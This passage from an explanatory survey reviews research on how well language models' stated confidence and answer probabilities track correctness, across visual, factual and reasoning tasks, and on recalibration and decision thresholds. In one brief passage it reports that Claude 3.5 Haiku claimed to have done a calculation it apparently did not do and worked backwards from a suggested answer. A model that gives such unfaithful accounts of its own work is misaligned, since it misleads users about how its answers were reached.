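*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared open models with and without written reasoning on four sets of questions, including photographs of pet breeds, where reasoning helps little. Reasoning made the probability of the final answer a poorer guide to whether it was right, even when accuracy improved. In one example, a model measuring an object grew more confident in the wrong length, three inches instead of two, as its reasoning approached that answer. Agreement among ten separately generated answers remained a reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

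### Separate scores for sight and inference

A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from reading the picture or from reasoning about it. Xuan and colleagues therefore asked for confidence in two stages. The model first described the picture and rated its confidence in the description, then solved the problem and gave a confidence that took the first rating into account. On the picture version of IsoBench, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL 72B's calibration error from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could account for about half of the improvement.

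Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, went further and trained models to give separate scores. The model describes the relevant parts of the picture, reasons about them and answers. It then rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence from 0 to 10. The method converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them by a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × v × r / (v + r),

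where v is visual confidence and r is reasoning confidence. If v is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the result is 0.64, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary average. The difference grows when one score is very low. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the ordinary average is 0.50. This suits problems in which a misread picture makes good reasoning useless.

The harmonic mean of the two scores isn't the probability that both steps are right. If the scores were independent probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, that probability would be 0.45, but their harmonic mean is about 0.64. The training makes up for this by rewarding the model when the combined score matches the outcome, so users shouldn't read either score on its own as a percentage.

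Training the visual score is difficult because the 12,000 training problems have no labels for whether a description is correct. Xiao and colleagues use a substitute signal that combines two measurements. First, they hide 80% of the picture at random and measure how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. Second, they measure how widely the model spread its probability across possible words. The signal is high when the description depends strongly on the picture and the probability was concentrated on a few words. The visual score earns more reward the closer it is to this signal.

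The signal separated correct picture descriptions from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75 when checked against Gemini 3 Pro's judgements of 1,500 descriptions. That makes it informative, but in many cases training would still reward confidence in a false description.

The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on four of the thirteen benchmarks, and the average over all thirteen. The strongest rival method, RLCR, trains the model to give one confidence score.

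| Questions | Accuracy untrained | Accuracy with two scores | ECE untrained | ECE with one score | ECE with two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 92% | 94% | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.035 |
| Everyday knowledge (A-OKVQA) | 84% | 88% | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.017 |
| Competition maths (MathVision) | 17% | 48% | 0.794 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
| Expert-level exams (MMMU-Pro) | 25% | 46% | 0.474 | 0.340 | 0.335 |
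| Average of thirteen | 52% | 73% | 0.421 | 0.167 | 0.098 |

The largest gains over the untrained model came on mathematics. The untrained model was already well calibrated on counting objects and answering everyday questions, which were easy for it. After training, discrimination on the counting task improved from an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.80, although calibration error rose slightly. The 8-billion-parameter model's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.401 to 0.071.

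The comparison with the untrained models exaggerates the benefit of the new scores. The smaller model's calibration error fell by 32 points, but its accuracy rose by 21 points, which alone could account for up to 21 points of that fall. Some of the figures for the untrained models also can't be right. On a set of school geometry problems, Xiao and colleagues report an accuracy of 51%, an ECE of 0.773 and an AUROC of 0.50 for the untrained model. An ECE that large would require much higher confidence in the wrong answers than in the right ones, which would put the AUROC below 0.5.

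Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, list an average ECE of 0.275 for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model over ten of the benchmarks, whereas the figures from *VL-Calibration* average 0.402. *VL-Calibration* also reports that the model got 91% right when counting objects but had an ECE of 0.332. Because a model that is wrong only 9% of the time has little room for overconfidence, these figures would make it underconfident by at least 15 points on a largely visual task. Given the discrepancy between the two papers and the errors elsewhere in the same column, this is weak evidence of a human-like pattern.

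The comparison with RLCR is more reliable because Xiao and colleagues trained both methods in the same setting. Their two-score method reduced the smaller model's average error from 0.167 to 0.098, while accuracy rose by only 2 points. Asking for two scores had little effect by itself. When they rewarded only the combined score, the error was 0.164. It fell to 0.121 when they added a reward for visual confidence, and to 0.098 when they also penalised visually uncertain words in wrong answers more heavily.

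The most direct evidence that the new scores respond to vision comes from Xiao and colleagues, who removed the images from problems that depend on them and recorded the models' average confidence.

| Smaller Qwen3-VL model | With the picture | Without the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93% | 70% |
| Trained to give one score | 94% | 53% |
| Trained to give two scores | 83% | 22% |

The untrained model was still 70% confident about pictures it couldn't see. Training with two scores greatly reduced this overconfidence, though a missing picture is much easier to detect than a misread angle. Xiao and colleagues also labelled the visual part of answers to 1,000 problems as correct or incorrect. The trained model gave lower visual confidence to the incorrect ones, while the untrained model gave high confidence to both. Even so, visual mistakes remained the main cause of the trained model's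 overconfident wrong answers.

The benefits were also smaller on other kinds of visual question. Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on samples from GQA, which asks about the contents of photographs, and MM-Vet, which mixes several visual skills. The smaller model's ECE rose from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA and from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet. The larger model's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.246 on GQA and from 0.405 to 0.344 on MM-Vet. No AUROC changed by more than 0.012, so the training barely changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

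### Does confidence depend on the model's own account?

When a model describes a picture, reasons about it and then rates its confidence, it appears to be judging what it has just written. Yang and colleagues tested this by altering parts of that text while keeping the picture and question the same, then measuring whether the model's confidence changed.

One experiment replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible confidence score before and after. The measure of difference runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones, and values up to 0.1 counted as practically no change. The table shows how often the replacement made practically no change with the smaller model on four sets of maths problems.

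| Part replaced | Untrained model | After VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The results for the answer are the most worrying, because two different answers to a maths problem usually can't both be right. The results for the description are harder to interpret, because Yang and colleagues asked another model to write alternative descriptions that were still consistent with the picture and led to the same answer. Confidence shouldn't change much between two accurate descriptions, so low sensitivity to wording could even be a good sign.

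Instead of replacing the model's description and reasoning, another experiment hid some or all of that text when the model produced its confidence score. Confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid up to three-quarters of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. Before VL-Calibration, the smaller model's average confidence was 4.3 points higher with the text visible than with all of it hidden; afterwards, it was 1.2 points lower. For the larger model, it was 7.9 points higher before and 1.8 points lower afterwards.

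A value near zero could mean that confidence ignores the account, as Yang and colleagues interpret it, but a model that used the account to judge its answers perfectly would also score zero. Suppose a model gets seven of ten answers right. Without its account, it can't tell which ones are right, so it gives all ten a confidence of 70%. With the account, it can tell, so it gives the seven right answers 100% and the three wrong ones 0%. Average confidence is 70% in both cases, although the account has changed every rating. The experiment can therefore show that access to the account doesn't raise average confidence, but not that the model makes no use of it.

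Their strongest test avoids both problems by introducing deliberate errors. For more than 18,000 problems, they took a good account written by a larger model that knew the correct answer, then changed one visual detail, one reasoning step or the final answer and left the rest as it was. A model that judged the account carefully should be less confident in the flawed version.

The models' confidence fell, but not by much. Averaged over the three kinds of error, the smaller model's confidence fell by 5.9 points before VL-Calibration training and 5.3 points after it. The larger model's fell by 8.4 points before and 6.5 after. So although the training greatly improved calibration, it didn't make either model better at noticing faults in an account.

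Some of the errors may have been hard to notice, because the altered descriptions and reasoning typically differed from the originals in less than 2% of their words. When Yang and colleagues showed a different model both versions, it picked out the flawed one about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. The difficulty of noticing the errors limits how large a fall in confidence we should expect, but 5 to 8 points is still small for errors that another model could usually find.

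False visual details had the least effect on confidence, even though they were no harder to find than the other errors. The other model identified 76% of them, compared with 72% of the faults in reasoning and 73% of the wrong answers. This is probably because of how the test was designed. A wrong answer contradicts the reasoning just before it, so a model can detect it by comparing two pieces of text. To detect a false visual detail, the model may have to compare the text with the picture. It also still has the picture, so it can base its visual confidence on that and ignore the description.

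The models' own expressions of doubt had little effect on their confidence either. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 23% of the smaller untrained model's accounts and 57% of the trained version's. Yang and colleagues measured confidence just before each phrase and again at the end of the sentence, with the answer held fixed. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 79% of cases for the untrained model and 49% for the trained one, and it did not fall consistently in either model.

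These findings are compatible with the fall in confidence when Xiao and colleagues removed the picture. The trained model may base its visual confidence on the picture and the question, without checking whether its description is true. That would also explain why it gave lower visual confidence to incorrect descriptions, since a crowded or ambiguous picture could both lower its confidence and cause it to misread something. In that case, a user could treat a low visual score as a sign that the picture is difficult, but couldn't treat a high one as confirmation of the details in the description.

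## What produces a model's confidence?

A model's confidence on a factual question may depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this inside two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

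At each layer of its calculation, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Ferrando and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this list down into a few recognisable parts:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of numbers, b is a constant, and each d is a feature, meaning a pattern that recurs across many texts. Each a is the strength of one feature, and nearly every a is zero for any single token. The researchers searched for features that were active on known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept those that worked best across all four kinds of name.

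The best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the film title "12 Angry Men". The best feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features for unknown names were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features affect whether a model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to Gemma 2 2B's internal numbers, the chat version declined almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it slightly more willing to answer, and it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. These additions were about twice the size of the model's normal activity, so they show what the features can do, but not necessarily what they usually do. The model also declined far less often when the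 researchers altered it so that it could no longer produce the unknown-name feature, which is stronger evidence of the features' normal role. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a feature for known names suppresses this behavior. It answered a question about Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

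The same error can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, the known-name feature can still suppress the default, and the model makes up a plausible answer. Like the football team in the question about German cities, familiarity is usually a good clue, but it misleads when the question is about a little-known fact about a well-known person.

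However, recognising a name seems only weakly linked to being confident in an answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew each name. It leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names, and adding either feature shifted its replies only slightly. The signal that could make the model decline nearly every question therefore had much less effect on its reports of its own knowledge.

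A different feature, in the earlier chat model Gemma 2B, came closer to tracking confidence in a particular answer. It was active on texts about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Its strength just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

### Is there a similar signal for sound reasoning?

A model can detect a familiar name as soon as it has read the question. Judging whether an argument is sound is harder, because soundness depends on how the steps fit together, and each step can look familiar even when the conclusion is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts.

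Anthropic examined several kinds of reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku but doesn't report a feature that marks a chain of steps as sound. Some of the examples suggest that the model has limited access to how it reached an answer. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the total and another to work out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the 1.

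In another example, the model was asked for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. It wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they suggested an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. The researchers' method shows only part of what happens inside the model, so it may have missed a calculation. But if a model can write the same kind of explanation whether or not it did the calculation, the explanation is a poor basis for the model's confidence.

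Some reasoning consists mainly of linked facts. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activated features for Texas and then combined them with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". A familiarity signal might help the model judge whether it knows each fact in such a chain, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong link between two facts the model knows well.

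Models may still have a signal for sound reasoning. In Kale's experiment, attempting the questions greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgement of its maths answers but made little difference on trivia. This suggests one way the kind of task could matter. A factual question may be enough by itself to predict whether the model can answer it, whereas the model may have to start working on a problem before its success can be predicted.

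### Two kinds of confidence that only partly agree

The evidence inside a model can affect both the probability it gives to an answer and the confidence it states, but not necessarily to the same degree. Kumaran and colleagues measured both in their study that calibrated GPT-4o's probabilities on factual questions. They also tested Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten to have four answer options. In a separate prompt, the model was shown its own answer and rated its confidence in it using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

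The correlation between the two kinds of confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better.

The models then got the same questions again, with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. In all four models, both kinds of confidence helped predict which questions the model would skip, and each added information that the other lacked, even though stated confidence was the poorer predictor of whether the answers were right.

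Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity to test whether confidence affects abstention or merely accompanies it. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with that on questions where the preference was weak, then added or subtracted the difference. The strongest push towards low confidence made the model abstain on 66.5% of questions, and the strongest push towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although it answered nearly three times as many. The signal strongly controlled whether the model answered, but it was not a very good guide to which questions the model would get wrong.

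Random variation and the coarse labels may explain part of the low correlation between the two kinds of confidence, but some of the difference is systematic. A weighted sum of Gemma's internal activity just before it answered predicted 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated, and 27 percentage points of this went beyond what the answer probabilities could predict.

The model's activity at the end of the question, before it had read the options, predicted almost nothing about either kind of confidence. If confidence depended largely on how familiar a name in the question was, we might expect that activity to predict it better. The researchers checked only this one position in the text, so they could have missed a signal stored at the name itself. Still, the result suggests that confidence on these questions depended mainly on how the model compared the possible answers. Since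 all the questions were factual, we can't tell from this study whether the two kinds of confidence agree more closely on recall than on reasoning.

### Confidence and commitment

A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), included harder questions and examined what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

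Kumaran tested whether the rating was better at predicting the later choice or the correctness of the answer, using

gap = AUROC for the choice − AUROC for correctness.

The first AUROC measures how well confidence separates answers the model kept from answers it withheld. A positive gap means confidence better predicts whether the model keeps an answer than whether the answer is right.

GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B took the four-option SimpleQA test and a set of ten-option science, technology and maths questions from MMLU-Pro without written reasoning.

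| Kind of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |
| Stated, ten labels | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |

With the ten labels, the gap was above 0.05 in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. At least three of the four models therefore showed it on each set, the factual questions and the harder science questions, so it isn't specific to recall or to reasoning.

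Some gap is unsurprising, because the rating and the later choice come from the same model, while correctness depends on facts the model may not have. But the answer probabilities also came from that model, and their gap was close to zero.

Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. He considers another explanation, that confidence is simply an imperfect estimate of correctness. If the model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off, such an estimate would still predict the choice to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness. To test this explanation, he removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

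This test shows that part of a model's stated confidence reflects something other than evidence for the answer, but that may not be a readiness to commit. The model might instead overrate some answers and underrate others for reasons unrelated to their accuracy, and make the same errors when it sees the answers again. Those errors would affect both its ratings and its choices, so they would predict the choices without predicting correctness. Under either explanation, this part of the rating doesn't help a user identify wrong answers. People can show a similar mismatch, as when Koriat's students bet more money on their wrong answers than on their right ones.

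Measurements inside Gemma 4 fit the idea of commitment better. Immediately after the model answered a SimpleQA question, its internal activity predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later keep the answer, but with an AUROC of only 0.66 whether the answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the later choice therefore appeared after the model had answered but before it was asked to choose. When Kumaran pushed the model's activity towards low stated confidence, using only the part of this pattern unrelated to the answer probabilities, the model withheld more answers.

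The gap was about as large in four reasoning models, which took up to two further tests of expert-level questions. It was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. The models and some of the questions were different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, but there is little sign that reasoning brings stated confidence closer to correctness than to commitment.

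The answer probabilities were much less useful in the reasoning models, which are usually close to certain by the time they give a final answer. Kumaran argues that these models' uncertainty is spread along the written reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than the answer probabilities in four of the seven combinations where he could compare the two. The advantage of answer probabilities in ordinary models therefore doesn't carry over to reasoning models, at least when researchers measure the probabilities at a single point.

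### The numbers on the scale

Even when a model's internal signal is good, its stated confidence depends on how it uses the answer scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on general exam questions (MMLU), school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen model most often gave 95, the two Llama 4 models 90, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Qwen model 100. The three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings.

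Each model's most common confidence score was the same on all three sets of questions, although its accuracy differed. When GPT-5.2 reported 95, it was right 89% of the time on the exam questions, 85% on the maths and 81% on the misconceptions. A model that tends to repeat one score will therefore look more overconfident on tasks where it is less accurate, even if it doesn't otherwise treat the tasks differently.

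The exact figures may be unreliable. For all six models, accuracy at the favourite number is exactly 4 points lower on the maths than on the exam questions, and exactly 4 points lower again on the misconceptions. Real measurements are very unlikely to be this regular. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 78% on school maths is also surprisingly low.

The preference for familiar numbers persisted when Dai and Wang changed the scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence at all, the models still gave ratings near the top. A rating of 80 is only halfway up that scale, so a model that keeps using its usual numbers will report a quite different level of confidence than it would on the standard scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

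Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20, but their evidence for it is weak. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 0.082 on the standard scale to 0.054 on the shorter one. These figures come from bins of equal width, which work poorly when most ratings are the same few numbers. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the error fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The efficiency of the ratings, which is a ratio, also rose on the shorter scale, but Dai and Wang calculated both parts of it from confidence and correctness on questions without two fixed choices. Cacioli withdrew his own estimates because he had used essentially the same method.

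Kumaran found a more extreme case of a favourite number: Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to the MMLU-Pro science questions, although none of the four models tested got even half of them right. Its ratings on the same scale were usable for SimpleQA. When Gemma 4 chose from the ten labels instead, its ratings of the same science answers did vary, and were higher for the answers it later kept. The numerical scale therefore caused at least part of the loss of information. Numerical ratings alone might have suggested that Gemma 4 could judge its recall of facts but not its answers to harder science questions.

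### Using confidence without reporting it

Researchers can avoid the problems with scales and labels by testing whether a model acts on its confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted two such tests from research on animals, which can't report how sure they are.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's correct answers. The model first gets the teammate's record on similar questions. If it has a useful internal confidence signal, it should keep the questions it is likely to get right and pass the others to the teammate. Ackerman measured the correlation between the model's decisions and whether it had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. He adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as question length and topic, because a model could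 rely on these without using any internal signal.

He used 447 graduate-level science questions from GPQA to test reasoning and 500 questions from SimpleQA to test factual knowledge. Both sets had multiple-choice and short-answer versions, so the format didn't differ between the two kinds of task. Difficulty was also well matched. With multiple choice, the models averaged 48% on both sets, and with short answers they did 4 points better on the factual questions. This is a much fairer comparison of recall and reasoning than most of the studies of stated confidence provide.

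Across 17 models, the correlations were weak, at most 0.3, and did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (p = 0.32). Correctness is a rough measure of what a model could have known about its chances of being right, so Ackerman also measured how closely decisions followed earlier uncertainty in the models that provided answer probabilities. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, but it also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question (p = 0.59).

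The models also used misleading clues. Several left more of the factual questions with numerical answers to their teammate, although they did better than average on those. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one version of the science questions and 8.6 on one version of the factual ones. Even when a model has some information about its own accuracy, it may not use that information well.

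In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its earlier answer. The prompt says that answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often models changed their answers when the prompt said only that the first response had been lost. Many changed more often when told they were wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. The difference between factual and reasoning questions was again not significant, although the evidence was less clear (p = 0.09).

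Ackerman had expected facts to have an advantage, since people seem to have a clearer sense of whether they know a fact than of whether they can solve a problem. He didn't test people, so this difference between the two is still a guess. The average result could also hide opposite differences in individual models, like those in Cacioli's Atlas. Because few of the models wrote out long reasoning, the tests provide little evidence about the kind of signal that might develop while a model solves a problem.

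### What could make confidence differ between tasks?

A difference in average overconfidence between tasks is weak evidence of a difference inside the model. The confidence scale, the wording of the request and a general tendency to commit to answers could all keep stated confidence high on both easy and hard tasks. Overconfidence would then be greater on hard tasks because accuracy is lower. This could explain many of the large gaps in overconfidence between easy trivia and hard logic puzzles, regardless of the model's internal signals.

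Differences in discrimination are more likely to come from the internal signal, because a general tendency to give high ratings needn't change their order. Recognising a name could help the model judge its chances on a factual question, a cue it lacks on a reasoning problem. Attempting a solution could have the opposite effect, by providing evidence that recalling a fact doesn't. This might explain why discrimination is better on recall in some studies and on reasoning in others.

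But rounding can create a false difference in discrimination too. Suppose a model's internal confidence on factual questions is 90% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, while on reasoning problems it is 96% and 93%. This internal confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly on both tasks, so its AUROC is 1 on each. If the model rounds to the nearest 5%, it will report 90% and 60% on the factual questions but 95% for every answer on the reasoning problems. The AUROC of its reported confidence is then 1 for recall and 0.5 for reasoning.

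In ordinary chat models, researchers can compare stated confidence with answer probabilities on the same questions. If only stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on reasoning questions, the problem probably lies in how the model reports its confidence. If both are worse, the model's internal evidence is probably weaker. The ideal-observer tests on pictures suggest that answer probabilities can reflect this evidence quite well in simple choices. The comparison is much less reliable in reasoning models, because their final answer probabilities are less informative.

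## How far can stated confidence be trusted when its error depends on the task?

The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested overstated their accuracy by 9 points on average, so a user might subtract 9 points from each stated confidence. The table shows how this would change the study's averages. The first two rows come from LifeEval, the test about ages at death.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Chance of being right | Error as reported | Error after the correction |
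|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeEval, widest margin | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points | −20.5 points |
| LifeEval, narrowest margin | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 | +15.6 |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 | −14 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 | +1 |
| Logic puzzles | 84% | 59% | +25 | +16 |

The correction moves confidence on the easy LifeEval questions further from actual accuracy and leaves confidence on the hard ones far too high. It works almost perfectly on true-or-false trivia but nearly triples the error on science trivia. The models reported about the same confidence on those two sets, 91% and 92%, so no rule that uses only reported confidence can raise it on one set and lower it on the other.

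A more flexible correction has the same problem. This straight line fits both LifeEval results exactly:

corrected confidence = 9.6 + 1.78 × (stated confidence − 34.2).

But it would turn the 84% on the logic puzzles into 98%, when the models got only 59% right.

A separate correction for each model doesn't solve the problem either, because the same model's error changes with the task. All twelve models in *Beyond Confidence* were more overconfident on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, by an average of 22 points. A GPT model's confidence was 11 points too high on the standard tasks and 37 points too high on the hard ones. A Claude model's was 2.5 points too low on the standard tasks and 20 points too high on the hard ones, so a correction based on the standard tasks would raise its confidence on the hard tasks, where it was already too high.

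### What a fixed threshold does

Many users need a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether to act on an answer or pass it to a person. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 unit, acting on a wrong one loses L, and passing the question on gains nothing. Acting then pays if

chance of being right > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on the model is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 80%. But the user doesn't know that chance and has only the model's stated confidence.

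A hypothetical model reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and 70% on the other half, whatever the task. On easy tasks, its 90%-confidence answers are right 98% of the time and its 70%-confidence answers are right 90% of the time. On hard tasks, those figures fall to 65% and 35%. A user asks 1,000 easy questions and 1,000 hard ones, and acts on an answer whenever the model reports at least 80% confidence.

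Under the same rule, the user acts on too few answers on the easy tasks and too many on the hard ones. On the easy tasks, the user acts on 500 answers, 10 of which are wrong, and skips another 500, even though 450 of those are right. Acting on the skipped answers too would have gained 450 − 4 × 50 = 250 units. On the hard tasks, the user also acts on 500 answers, but 175 are wrong, so the user loses 375 units.

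If nine-tenths of the questions are easy, 5.3% of the answers the user acts on are wrong. That figure rises to 18.5% if half are easy and half are hard. The model's stated confidence would not reveal the change, because it is still 90% on half of the answers.

The same confidence threshold can accept a larger share of answers in one language than in another. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that choose between fixed options and return a probability for each. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages and accepted any answer with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's model correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English version passed. Over all requests, the threshold accepted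 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese.

The accepted answers were rarely wrong, at most 8.2% of the time in any language on any of the three services. The threshold's main fault was therefore sending many correct answers to a person, more often for some users than for others. Translating the requests into English first nearly removed this difference. The threshold used answer probabilities rather than stated confidence, but a threshold on either has the same weakness.

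### Recalibrating each kind of task

A user who has questions with known answers can fit a correction for each kind of task. Two common methods work on the logit of the confidence, ln(p / (1 − p)). Temperature scaling, which made GPT-4o's answer probabilities less extreme, divides the logit by a number T. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it can move a stated confidence from one side of 50% to the other.

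Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. In their main experiment, eight small open models stated the probability that another model's answer was right, on eight tasks that included school maths, summarising and writing code. Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the task itself.

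Borrowed corrections helped on average, probably because these models were so badly calibrated that most ways of softening their confidence brought it closer to their actual accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on the other seven tasks together improved the average score almost as much as the 16 examples did. But for four better-calibrated models, borrowed Platt scaling did harm more often than not. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result. The models were also judging another model's answers, and the benefit could be larger or smaller when they judge their own.

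Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labelled examples from it, unless it makes an assumption about how the tasks are related. Suppose a model states the same confidence on two tasks whose questions look identical, but is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. Without answers to check, a method must give both tasks the same corrected confidence, which will be at least 25 points wrong on one of them.

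This proof covers the worst case, and real tasks may have more in common. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a separately trained confidence estimator remained well calibrated when moved from maths to factual questions. In *CALIBER* (2026), training a model to report its confidence before and after solving maths problems also improved calibration on other subjects, though noticeable errors remained. Steyvers and Peters conclude from earlier studies that training can improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but that the improvement only partly carries over to other subjects.

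A correction can also fail when the task is still "maths" or "trivia" but the questions get harder. In the earlier example, a correction fitted when nine-tenths of the questions are easy would turn a report of 90% into about 95%. If half the questions are then hard, only 81.5% of the answers reported at 90% are right, so the uncorrected figure would have been closer. A user needs new labelled examples whenever the questions might have changed.

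A more basic limit of recalibration is that it can reduce calibration error without making it easier to tell which answers are right. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on exam questions translated into 16 African languages. The models were far less accurate on these than on the English originals. Platt scaling, applied separately to each language, cut the calibration error of their answer probabilities from 0.43 to about 0.05. But if the models had to match their overall English error rate by answering only the questions they were most confident about, they could answer only 7.5% of the African-language questions, no more than before the correction.

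The correction left the order of the answers unchanged, so the share didn't rise. If a model's reported confidence was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one before the correction, it was still higher afterwards. Grimbly found the same with stated confidence, whose calibration error fell to 0.04 while its AUROC remained near chance.

### Ranking the answers

A user who can check only a fixed number of answers can check those with the lowest confidence and accept the rest. This requires discrimination but not calibration.

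How much this helps depends on how good the ranking is. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate among accepted answers to 5%, a user has to discard 52% of the right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, that leaves about 360 right and 19 wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, the user still loses about 28% of the right answers. The loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

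The ranking is also poorest on the hardest questions, where the user needs it most. In Grimbly's study, the models' answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 on all the English questions but only 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Much of the apparent skill on the full set came from telling easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help a user whose questions are all hard, though it is useful for a mixed set.

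Task-dependent error also affects rankings that mix answers from different tasks. Suppose the user in the earlier example can act on only 1,000 of the 2,000 answers. Choosing those with the highest stated confidence gives 500 easy answers and 500 hard ones, of which 81.5% are right. If the user instead chose all the easy answers, including those with 70% stated confidence, 94% would be right. Ranking is therefore safer within one kind of task, or after a separate correction for each.

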